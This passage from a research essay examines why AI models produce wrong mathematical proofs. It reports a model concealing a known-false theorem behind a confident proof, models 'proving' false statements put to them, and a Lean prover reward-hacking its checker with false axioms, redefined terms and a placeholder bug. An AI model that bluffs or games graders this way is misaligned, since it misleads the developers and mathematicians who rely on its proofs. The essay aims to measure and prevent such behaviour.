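For the selection argument, this means that even before any training on proof grades, models write some wrong proofs that model graders accept. The other causes of wrong proofs are therefore only partly alternatives to grader training, because they also produce errors that it can reinforce.

Scores are now much higher. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. A jury of three models marked the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution and changed few of the marks. Individual graders were less reliable. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, while the human review gave them 47.0%.

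### Imitation, final answers and bluffing

A language model first learns to predict existing text. Nearly all published proofs are finished and confident, and textbooks seldom include failed attempts. A model that learned only from such text would write in the same confident tone whether or not its argument worked.

Some of the models' behavior in the 2025 test fits this explanation. For example, o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial", as mathematicians do when a step really is trivial. In all four attempts at Problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the judges couldn't find. But Petrov and colleagues suspect that Gemini invented sources because it had trained with internet access and had none during the test.

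Final-answer rewards leave more specific traces. Developers usually tell a model to put its answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many models drew boxes in the olympiad test even though most of the problems had no answer to box. On Problem 5, which asks for all values of *k* with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly found that every even number qualifies, but then mistakenly boxed only the number 2. The models also tended to check a few small cases and assert the general pattern, a habit that final-answer rewards reinforce whenever it produces the right number.

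A third cause is that most rewards give nothing for admitting failure, as the section on selection explained. In *System card*, a thread in the Lean community's chat archive, Taucher (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 4's behaviour in reinforcement learning. The model concluded in its private reasoning that the theorem it had to prove could not be true, but its answer left this out and offered a plausible-looking proof. A model can therefore bluff even when it sees the problem, though one transcript can't show how common this is or which reward produced it.

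Newer models often admit failure when the prompt allows it. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models 200 open conjectures and accepted "unresolved" as a verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol left 118 unresolved on the first pass, and 75 were still unresolved after two stronger models had tried. The models claimed a proof or a counterexample for the other 125, and a fresh copy of the same model rejected about 20 of these. No expert checked the rest, so the number of bluffs is unknown.

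### Proving what the user asks for

A model may also write a wrong proof because the user asked for a proof of something false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) measured this with 504 altered problems from 2025 competitions. GPT-5-mini used the official solution to turn each problem into a false but plausible theorem, and an IMO medallist refined the results. One USAMO problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none.

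GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 29.0% of the false theorems, while DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.2%. GPT-5 did worse on harder problems, accepting the false version of 21.5% of the proof problems whose true version it could solve and 47.7% of those it couldn't. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement first lowered its rate by 34 percentage points.

Deference to the user can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the researchers edited the conversation so that the false theorem seemed to be the model's own suggestion, and the rate rose by up to 15.6 points. Models can also miss what their own work shows. In *QEDBENCH*, an expert found that o3-deep-research had done all the work needed to refute a false algebra statement, but failed to recognize this and still asserted that the statement was true.

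*BrokenMath* had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write four answers to each false theorem and then pick the best in a knockout tournament. This lowered its rate of false proofs from 55.6% to about 50%. The rate would have fallen to about 43% if the model had picked an honest answer whenever it had written one. So the model, acting as grader, often picked a false proof over an honest correction. Training on such choices would make false proofs more common.

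*Beyond Benchmarks* has a harder version of the test, BrokenArXiv, with 87 false statements based on the abstracts of research papers from February to April 2026. A model fails if it claims to prove a statement and passes if it says the statement is false or admits that it can't find a proof.

| Model (results as of May 2026) | USAMO 2026 score | False research statements it claimed to prove |
|---|---|---|
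| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 95.5% |

Models that were better at solving problems made fewer false claims, but skill isn't the only factor. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same olympiad score, but GPT-5.5 made fewer than half as many false claims. A change in training could explain this, but we can't tell which change from the scores.

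Models may learn to agree with false premises from training that rewards approval. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev cite earlier work showing that human raters and reward models favour persuasive but untruthful answers. Most chat models learn from ratings of their answers, so graders can influence a model even if it never trained on proof grades.

### What each cause predicts

The causes can all operate in the same model, but each would leave a different pattern of errors.

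| Cause | Errors it predicts | Change as training on proof grades continues |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of finished proofs | All kinds, including those the grader easily catches | No growth |
| Final-answer rewards | Patterns asserted from small cases, needless boxed answers | Should fade, unless the grader also rewards them |
| Rewards for attempts over admissions | Complete-looking proofs of problems the model can't solve | More bluffing, but no shift toward one kind of error |
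| Agreement with a false premise | Proofs of false statements | No growth if the training problems are true |
| Training on a grader's verdicts | Kinds that this particular grader misses | A growing share of the errors |

A model can make errors of all kinds but make some more often than others. In the 2025 olympiad test, flawed logic was the most common error, and most models rarely made mistakes in algebra or arithmetic. *IMProofBench* found logical errors in 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's research-level answers, and each other kind of error in well under 20%. If a grader is also weak at spotting flawed logic, imitation and grader training would both produce many logical errors. Testing only the finished model therefore can't show which one caused them, but testing a series of snapshots from one training run could.

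### A comparison that would separate the causes

Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. The comparison would work as follows:

1. Take several checkpoints from one run, including the one just before training on proof grades began, and have each attempt the same new problems.
2. Remove anything that identifies the checkpoint and shuffle the proofs.
3. Have mathematicians mark each proof and record the type of every serious error, without seeing the training grader's scores.
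4. Use the wrong proofs from the first checkpoint to measure how often the training grader misses each type of error.
5. Test whether the types it missed most often make up a growing share of the errors at later checkpoints.

The researchers must finish the fourth step before they see which errors the mathematicians recorded at the later checkpoints. Otherwise, they could label whatever errors they found as the grader's weak points. They should also report the share of *all* attempts that contain a missed error, because the share among wrong proofs can rise while the model improves, as it does on the easier problem in the earlier table.

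Recording every serious error also matters. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark with expert marking, has experts record the position of the first fatal error and any repairable errors before it, but not later errors. This is sensible for grading but could mislead here. Suppose a proof has an arithmetic mistake in line 3 and an unproved claim in line 10. If training removes the arithmetic mistake, the unproved claim becomes the first fatal error, and the records show a shift toward unproved claims even though the claim was already there.

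Later checkpoints will also solve more of the easy problems, so their errors will be mainly on hard ones, where different mistakes may be common. Comparing errors on the same problems would reduce this effect. A second run from the same starting point, with final-answer rewards instead of proof grades, would show which changes occur without the grader. Another run against a grader with different weaknesses would be an even better test, because the errors should change with the grader if grader training is the cause.

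This comparison would take a moderate amount of work. Suppose the error types that the grader usually misses rise from 20% to 30% of wrong proofs. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 300 wrong proofs from each of two checkpoints, or somewhat more if many concern the same problem. With two experts reading each proof, that makes 1,200 readings, or about 12 weeks' work for one person at the pace of the Open Proof Corpus judges. Recording every error would take longer.

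This design would test whether training leads the model to make errors that the grader misses. To test whether experts also miss those errors, researchers could add false theorems like those in *BrokenMath*. Any proof of a false theorem is wrong, so researchers could count how many of these proofs the experts accept at each checkpoint. The theorems couldn't be obviously false, because an expert who knows that a theorem is false can reject the proof without finding the error.

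MiniMax has published the closest thing to this comparison. It checked the rewards from its M2 run against a second grader, but that grader was probably also a model, and MiniMax didn't track types of error over the run.

### What laboratories disclose

Developers of open models have described their proof rewards in some detail. DeepSeek and MiniMax explain how their model graders work, and Nvidia's researchers released enough material for others to repeat a run and save its checkpoints.

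Much less is public about the leading closed models. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI claimed that its 2025 gold-medal model was not specific to the olympiad and used only general-purpose techniques. That description would fit training on final answers, on a model grader's verdicts, or on both. Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4 includes a transcript of a bluff, which is more informative than a benchmark score, but one transcript can't show whether such bluffs became more common during training.

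To identify the cause of a closed model's wrong proofs, outsiders would need to know what the reward was, which errors the grader missed, and how the highest-scoring proofs changed during training. Laboratories that train on proof grades already have the scores and could save the proofs. They could then compare the highest-scoring proofs from different stages of training themselves, or let outside mathematicians do it without publishing the model.

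## Can the grader improve as fast as the model it grades?

The selection argument assumes a fixed grader, but developers can retrain the grader during the run to catch errors it used to miss. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for DeepSeekMath-V2. MiniMax considered the same approach for its own models and rejected it. Success depends on where the new training labels come from, because a grader can't learn to catch an error if proofs containing it are labeled correct.

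### Training the grader and checking its criticisms

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The grader then learned to list a proof's flaws and predict the mathematician's score, without seeing a reference solution. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its predicted score and the mathematician's.

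Under the grader's instructions, a proof can't rely on a cited result without proving it. This rule would catch many of the invented or misquoted theorems that models cite. It suits olympiad problems, but almost every research paper would fail it.

The grader could earn full reward for correctly giving a proof a score of 0, even if it had invented the flaws it listed. To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts mark the grader's criticisms, then used those marks to train a second grader to judge whether the listed flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's mark.

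The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second grader judged that quality and had also helped set the reward, so part of the rise could be reward hacking.

The second grader is also better at catching false criticisms than missed errors, because an error the first grader overlooks isn't on the list the second grader checks. The second grader therefore mainly protects correct proofs from unfair rejection.

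### Rewarding honest self-assessment

When Shao and colleagues asked the proof-writing model to assess its own proofs, it tended to rate them correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. They therefore required the model to add a self-assessment to each proof, and they gave the grader's score for the proof a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. To earn the full 0.24, the self-assessment had to give the proof the same score as the grader did and contain sound criticism.

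| Grader's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the model has written a wrong proof that passes the grader with probability *p*. Calling the proof correct earns an average reward of *p*, and calling it wrong earns up to 0.24 + 0.52*p*. Bluffing therefore earns a higher reward only if *p* is above one half. Like the partial reward for admitting failure discussed earlier, this scoring discourages only the bluffs that the grader usually catches.

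If the model notices an error that the grader always misses, admitting it lowers the model's reward by 0.24, because the self-assessment is rewarded for agreeing with the grader. The prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", which is false for such errors.

### Replacing the human labels

As the model improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to label new proofs. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the work:

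1. The grader checks each new proof several times.
2. If a check reports a flaw, the second grader examines the report several times, and a majority of its verdicts must confirm it.
3. If enough of the checks with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score as its label. If no check found a genuine flaw, the label is 1. Other proofs are discarded or go to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

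The procedure can teach the grader to catch errors it usually misses, but it can also reinforce the grader's blind spots. Suppose a single check catches a certain error one time in ten. Out of 64 checks, about six will find it, so the proof can get the right label, and the next grader learns to catch in one check what used to take many. But if no check finds an error in a flawed proof, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next grader is trained to accept proofs like it.

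The writer also started each round from the trained grader's weights, and from the second round on, the grader started from a model that could both write and grade proofs. The two probably miss many of the same errors, so the writer's self-assessment is unlikely to catch one that the grader misses.

### Which results did experts mark?

| Test | Result for DeepSeekMath-V2 | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
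| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate competition | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) | Experts |
| 91 in-house problems at Chinese high-school league level | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas | Its own grader |
| IMO Shortlist 2024 (31 problems) | Scores rise with repeated revision | Its own grader |

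The results from its own grader are much weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to satisfy this grader, unlike the two competing models, so the comparison favours it. On the Shortlist problems, the model also revised its proofs by the same standard that the grader then applied, so its scores would rise even if some revisions only made errors harder for the grader to detect.

The expert marks are more convincing. For the three contests, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of the fully solved problems passed every check, and that on the other problems the model typically identified the real flaws in its proofs.

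This is a good sign, but the sample is small. The experts judged 20 of the 24 contest problems fully solved. Even if no wrong proof passed all 64 checks, 20 correct proofs out of 20 would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14% (the 95% upper bound). Like other scores of finished systems, the experts' marks also don't show what happened during training.

### What can repeated checking do?

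If each check independently has a 40% chance of missing a flaw, four checks will all miss it 2.6% of the time, and 64 checks will almost never all miss it. But this holds only for flaws the grader has some chance of catching.

Suppose half of all proofs are wrong, every correct proof passes, and 5% of the wrong proofs lie in the grader's blind spot. After 64 checks, the grader accepts 50 correct proofs and 2.5 wrong ones out of every 100, so about 5% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If training moves half of the wrong proofs into the blind spot, the grader accepts 25 wrong proofs along with the 50 correct ones, and a third of the accepted proofs are wrong.

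| Checks per proof | Accepted proofs that are wrong, with 5% of wrong proofs in the blind spot | The same, with 50% in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 41% |
| 4 | 7% | 34% |
| 64 | 5% | 33% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few checks. The developers also can't tell from the checks which column applies to them, because a proof with a blind-spot error passes all 64 checks, just as a correct proof does.

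Requiring a proof to pass every check also means rejecting some correct ones. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of correct proofs, only 53% of them will pass all 64. DeepSeek's second grader reduces the number of invented flaws, which makes it practical to require proofs to pass many checks.

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how independent real checks are. To label proofs for training a grader, the researchers collected five verdicts in total on each proof from three models, and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 batches, each with its own combination of problem source, writing method and model. The verdicts had to match human judgments at least 75% of the time in the first round of checks, 80% in the second and 90% in the third, and 12 of the 30 batches failed.

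If the verdicts were independent and each was wrong 30% of the time, only about 1.4% of the unanimous ones would be wrong. A few batches may have failed by chance, because some human samples contained only about 30 proofs, but 12 failures are hard to explain without shared errors. In the batches that passed, people agreed with the models 94.3% of the time. Human error could explain much of the remaining disagreement, since the Open Proof Corpus judges had an estimated error rate of about 5%. The disagreements also include correct proofs that the models rejected.

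### How accurate are the graders?

Model graders can be quite good on competition problems with reference solutions. Ma and colleagues tested them on ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs of 145 problems that experts had marked from 0 to 7. Their best grader, ProofGrader, gives a strong model the reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it several times and combines the marks. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. Two experts marking the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

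Ma and colleagues also used graders to pick the best of 16 proofs. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a simple right-or-wrong grader and 4.62 for human selection. ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the simple grader and human selection.

But blind spots are unlikely to matter when the choice is among only 16 proofs. If 1% of a model's attempts contain an error that the grader always misses, a set of 16 has a 15% chance of including at least one such attempt. The training run of 160,000 attempts imagined earlier would include about 1,600, and each would make the error more likely in later attempts.

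Graders do worse on university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH*, seven models and human experts marked the same set of more than 1,300 proofs of 272 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false positive rate, at 38.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, at 74.8%. These rates include near misses, because a proof counted as correct only if the experts gave it at least 0.9 out of 1. A proof that confuses two kinds of convergence might get 0.75, for example. It makes sense to count near misses because they are among the most persuasive wrong proofs.

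Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs in *QEDBENCH*, so only about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed was wrong. As with Grayzel's graders, this share would rise on harder problems. If only one proof in ten were correct, about four in five of the proofs it passed would be wrong. Newer models may be better graders.

The graders' errors also varied with the kind of mathematics. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on average, while in complex analysis some graders were harsher than the experts. Training on mixed problems against a grader with both biases would reward bad combinatorics proofs and penalize good complex analysis proofs. More detailed instructions didn't help much. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's marks and the experts' was 0.69 under general criteria and 0.67 under stricter, course-specific ones.

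### Do graders learn mathematics or style?

Nvidia researchers found that it's easy to overestimate graders. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right on 65% of the test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens.

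The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to grade proofs. On a set of recent competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested the grader on solutions to 19 hard problems with known answers. Half of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, and a good grader should reject all of these.

Before training, 60% of the solutions the grader accepted had the right answer. Afterwards, 63% did, a difference within the noise. These figures imply that training cut its acceptance rate from about 67% to 17% for solutions with right answers, and from about 44% to 10% for those with wrong answers. The grader became stricter but not much better at telling right from wrong. Some of the solutions with right answers may have deserved rejection for bad reasoning, but none with wrong answers should have been accepted. Mahdavi and colleagues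 suspect that the model mainly learned to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications. A proof writer could satisfy such a grader by supplying wrong justifications.

Averaging the scores of different graders, a weaker safeguard than MiniMax's lowest-score rule, generally didn't beat the best single grader in the same study.

Yang and colleagues report better results from training, which raised their largest grader's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 human-labelled proofs. But they also had to stop graders from exploiting the reward. Early in training, graders tended to write short responses when they accepted a proof, while finding an error took a long analysis. The standard form of GRPO gives each word of a short rewarded response more weight, so it reinforced quick approval. The researchers changed the weighting and gave no reward for verdicts with garbled or repetitive reasoning.

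### Training on deliberate deception

Researchers can train a model to look for the grader's weaknesses instead of waiting for it to find them by accident. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model to solve school word problems in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller grader, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. They then retrained the grader on solutions from all rounds so far, using the known answers as labels, and repeated the cycle.

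The grader became harder to fool. Although it was pretrained with about a hundredth of the writer's computing power, it withstood every attack after the first round, each lasting up to 8,000 training steps. Human judges working under time pressure also found the helpful solutions easier to assess as training continued. They found the sneaky solutions harder to assess, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, it is evidence that errors which fool a better grader also fool people more often.

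In one variant, which is closer to ordinary training against a grader, the writer had no assigned role and earned only the grader's score. Each round ran until the writer's accuracy fell below 20%, and the researchers then retrained the grader on samples from that round. Accuracy generally took longer to fall that far in later rounds. So a grader can catch up with the writer, at least on easy problems, if someone knows which solutions are wrong.

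That condition is hard to meet for proofs. The game took its labels from final answers, which can't show whether a proof is valid. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains graders of prose proofs with step-by-step supervision grounded in Lean, so the labels don't have to come from final answers or a model's judgment.

The grader's size also mattered, because a grader as large as the writer didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a writer can more easily simulate the mistakes of a grader that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. This result is a concern for DeepSeek's method, in which the writer and the grader start from the same weights.

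The game also made the writer less accurate than training on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a grader can check it. On school word problems, this system got 56.9% right, compared with 22.3% for the paper's version of the original game and 57.0% for the solver alone. The models were small, and no people tested whether the rewritten solutions were easier to check.

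If the solver is wrong, the rewriting model may produce a more persuasive wrong solution. The formal version of Kim and Lee's game encourages this by giving the rewriting model a higher reward for making the solver's answer convincing, whether or not the answer is right. For the actual training, they changed the reward so that it was no longer positive for a convincing version of a wrong answer.

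*Verify to Amplify* (2026) learns a reliable grader for a fixed writer instead of training the writer. The grader therefore doesn't have to keep up with an improving writer, but the guarantee of its reliability may not hold if developers later train the writer against it.

### Auditing a fraction of the proofs

A better grader may be too slow or expensive to check every proof, but it could check some of them. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied which accepted answers to audit and what reward to give when an audit exposes a cheat. The main task was programming, where a model could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the weaker grader then ran. The stronger grader was the problem's real test suite.

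Their method relies on GRPO scoring each answer relative to the others in its group. If a cheat is the only one of 16 answers accepted, GRPO reinforces it strongly, with an advantage of 3.75 in their setup. If 15 of the 16 are accepted, the same cheat gets an advantage of only 0.25. The researchers therefore audited the groups with the fewest accepted answers first. For proofs, the mathematicians would start with the hardest problems, where the selection argument also implies the most trouble.

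They also punished a cheat more than an ordinary failure. An accepted program earned 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a cheat exposed by an audit −2.5, which is as far below an ordinary failure as an accepted program is above it. If every accepted answer in a group were a cheat and cheats got the ordinary failure score, all 16 answers would score the same and the model would learn nothing from the group. The harsher penalty makes the model less likely to cheat.

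| Share of accepted programs audited | Groups audited first | Cheating in the last ten training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| 33% | Random | 36–52% |
| 33% | Fewest accepted answers | Near zero |
| 20% | Fewest accepted answers | 0.1–0.3% |
| 10% | Fewest accepted answers | 40–45% |

Auditing 10% of the answers was too little with the standard penalty, but it worked in one run with corrections about three times as large. Random audits can also work if the corrections compensate for the answers that nobody checked. In a second task, two methods of this kind suppressed cheating, but the resulting models were about 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained with the targeted audits.

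The experiments used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and lasted only 40 steps. They started when about a quarter of the answers were already cheats. Li and colleagues did not test whether cheating returns in longer runs.

The time and money needed to audit proofs depend on who audits them. Suppose the grader accepts half of the 160,000 proofs in the imagined run, and mathematicians audit a fifth of the accepted ones. Those 16,000 proofs would take the 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus about three months. A model could audit them for about $2,600, at the highest price Grayzel paid per proof.

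The cheaper option brings back the original problem. The stronger grader in Li and colleagues' tasks was a program that they treated as reliable, and they warn that a grader with blind spots would push the model toward those blind spots. Miranda (2026) notes in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* that even a panel of strong models can be "confidently wrong together". He proposes that a formal checker verify the proof and that judges decide only whether the formal statement is the intended one.

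## Does a formal proof checker remove the incentive to cheat?

Miranda's proposal relies on the formal checker being harder to fool than a panel of models. Confident wording and a tidy layout certainly have no effect on Lean's kernel, which never receives any prose. But a model in training gets its reward when a program records a pass, and other software sits between that program and the kernel. Models have already gotten passes for wrong proofs by exploiting flaws in that software. In July 2026, a wrong proof also got past the kernel itself, though that proof didn't come from training.

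### What happens when Lean checks a proof

The training program puts the model's text into a file with the theorem and runs Lean on the file. Lean's front end translates the source code into a complete derivation, called a *proof term*, for the kernel to check. Lean then reports any errors and warnings, and the training program computes a reward from the report.

A sound pass means the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, the statements it accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. Users can add others, but a proof that relies on them is only as reliable as those axioms. A single contradictory axiom lets Lean prove every statement and its negation.

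Lean also has a placeholder called "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof so that a mathematician can outline an argument and fill the gaps later. Internally, it is an axiom that can prove any statement, and Lean normally warns the user when a proof uses it. A separate command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including this one.

| Layer | What it does | How a wrong proof can pass |
|---|---|---|
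| Training program | Runs Lean and sets the reward | The file changes what the theorem means, and the program doesn't notice |
| Front end | Translates source code into a proof term | Lean fails to report a gap |
| Kernel | Checks the proof term | A bug makes it accept an invalid term |

For years, Lean's users worried mainly about honest mistakes. In a 2023 discussion in the Lean community's chat archive, one participant wrote that people don't usually use Lean proofs in adversarial situations, and that the most realistic abuse he could think of was academic fraud. Lean's official guide to validating proofs now distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones that try to mislead the reader. Proofs from reinforcement learning need the precautions meant for malicious proofs even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone, because training reinforces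 any proof that passes the checker.

### Cheating the training program

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model that the Chinese technology company Meituan trained to write Lean proofs. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, its proofs' pass rate jumped. The researchers found that the reward program checked only that the file compiled and that the definition of the target theorem was unchanged. The model could edit everything else in the file, since legitimate proofs often need extra imports, definitions and lemmas.

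The researchers sorted the cheating into nine kinds. For example, the model could add a false axiom or an extra assumption, make Lean stop reading before the theorem, or redefine a term that the theorem uses.

A problem from the 2025 Putnam competition illustrates how a proof can pass a formal checker without solving the intended problem. It concerns a non-empty set *S* of positive integers such that, whenever *n* is in *S*, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The task is to show that *S* contains every positive integer. This becomes trivial if the file redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other. The theorem still reads the same, and the kernel makes no mistake in accepting the proof, because the proof is valid under the new definition.

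To fix the reward, the researchers wrote a program that breaks the submitted file into its grammatical parts and compares them with the original problem. They went back to step 80 and resumed training with this stricter check. Then they had the exploiting model and the repaired one each write 1,024 proofs:

| Proofs that passed | Exploiting model (step 100) | Repaired model (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
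| File compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Stricter check also passed | 27.9% | 48.7% |

If the stricter check is right, 738 of the exploiting model's proofs were wrong, and the old checks accepted 713 of them, a false positive rate of about 97%. This is close to the limiting case of the selection argument, in which the grader accepts everything the trained model writes. The check that the target theorem was unchanged rejected only four of the proofs that compiled, because it was part of the reward and the model had learned to satisfy it.

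The repaired model wrote many more valid proofs, which suggests that cheating had displaced honest work. But the paper gives no figure for step 80, so it isn't clear whether the exploiting model got worse or only improved more slowly. The stricter check may also reject some honest proofs, such as those that introduce harmless notation.

The repair didn't stop the cheating at once. Of the 702 proofs by the repaired model that passed the old checks, 203 failed the stricter one. This is probably because training resumed after cheating had started to spread, and 16 more steps weren't enough to undo it.

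This run is strong evidence that training finds errors the grader misses, because nobody planted the exploits and the model came to rely on them within about 20 steps. It provides little evidence about whether experts would miss them too. A person who opened the file would quickly notice a false axiom, though a redefined symbol is easier to miss in a long file.

A blanket ban on axioms and placeholders wouldn't work, because both have legitimate uses in Meituan's system. One of the model's tasks is to write an outline that splits a theorem into lemmas, with placeholders for their proofs. During a long search, the system also gives the model already proved lemmas as axioms, to save space. The reward program therefore needs rules for which gaps and axioms are allowed at each stage.

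### The placeholder that Lean didn't report

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, exploited a flaw in the front end. Some of its proofs contained a command that searches Lean's library for a useful lemma. The command is meant for interactive use by a person, and *LeanTree* (2025) explains that it counts as a placeholder if it stays in a finished proof.

In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug could suppress the usual warning, making an unfinished proof look complete. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found the problem in at least three proofs that DeepSeek had claimed as successes.

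One member of the Lean community's chat (2025) thought ordinary compilation would have caught the error. Jason Rute replied that the faulty proof had passed the editor, the normal build and a separate tool, lean4checker. The bug had kept Lean from adding the theorem to its stored results, so lean4checker never checked it.

DeepSeek released two sizes of the model, and the smaller one did better on some problems about cardinal numbers. *LeanTree* suggests that the smaller model may have learned to exploit the search command while the larger one hadn't. If so, its apparent new mathematical skill was partly the result of a bug.

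Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much this matters. They collected every proof that compiled in their experiments with three models and had Lean list the axioms it depends on. They compared sampling complete proofs independently with a guided search, which splits the problem into steps and puts more effort into the branches where earlier attempts compiled. The table shows the smaller DeepSeek model's results on 659 Putnam problems.

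| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With independent sampling, four times as many attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but the audit confirmed only one of them. The guided search produced more fake solutions than sampling, though it also found more real ones. At 128 attempts, the share of fakes was almost the same for both methods, at 43–44%. Bodla and Yang don't blame the search for the fakes. Each result comes from a single run.

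The other two models, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, produced no proofs that depended on the placeholder. The DeepSeek model's attempts at the exploit failed on the study's physics problems, perhaps because it lacked the physics knowledge to build the context the exploit needs. A model therefore won't necessarily exploit an available flaw on every kind of problem, or at all.

The audit ran on Lean 4.15.0, although version 4.20.0 had already fixed the bug. Meituan's system also used version 4.15. Researchers often stay on an old version to keep their results comparable, so training can keep rewarding proofs that exploit a known bug long after a newer version has fixed it.

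Listing the axioms a proof uses exposes hidden placeholders and added axioms, but not the trick with "divides", which needs neither. It also helps with some newer flaws in the software around the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof as checked. The security company's researchers found the flaw while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The flaw is in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel, and listing the axioms exposes the fake proof because an extra one appears.

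### A false disproof that passed two kernels

The Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholder, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

Kumar had found a bug in the kernel and published the file himself, and nothing suggests that a model had learned the exploit for reward in training. The case still shows that a wrong proof can pass every layer, and that current models can help to write one.

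Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. For certain complicated data types, the kernel builds an auxiliary version of the type. If the type has a parameter it never uses, the kernel drops that parameter from the auxiliary version before checking it. An invalid expression in that position could lead the kernel to accept a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. The Collatz conjecture was therefore incidental, since the bug could have "proved" it just as easily.

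Lean's front end does check the missing expression and would have rejected it. The exploit bypassed the front end with a *metaprogram*, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file and can send definitions straight to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix one hour later.

Kumar's file also passed an old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote from scratch in another programming language. That version didn't have the kernel's bug, but it had a different one. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and the fix was only a week old. The file passed both checkers because the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

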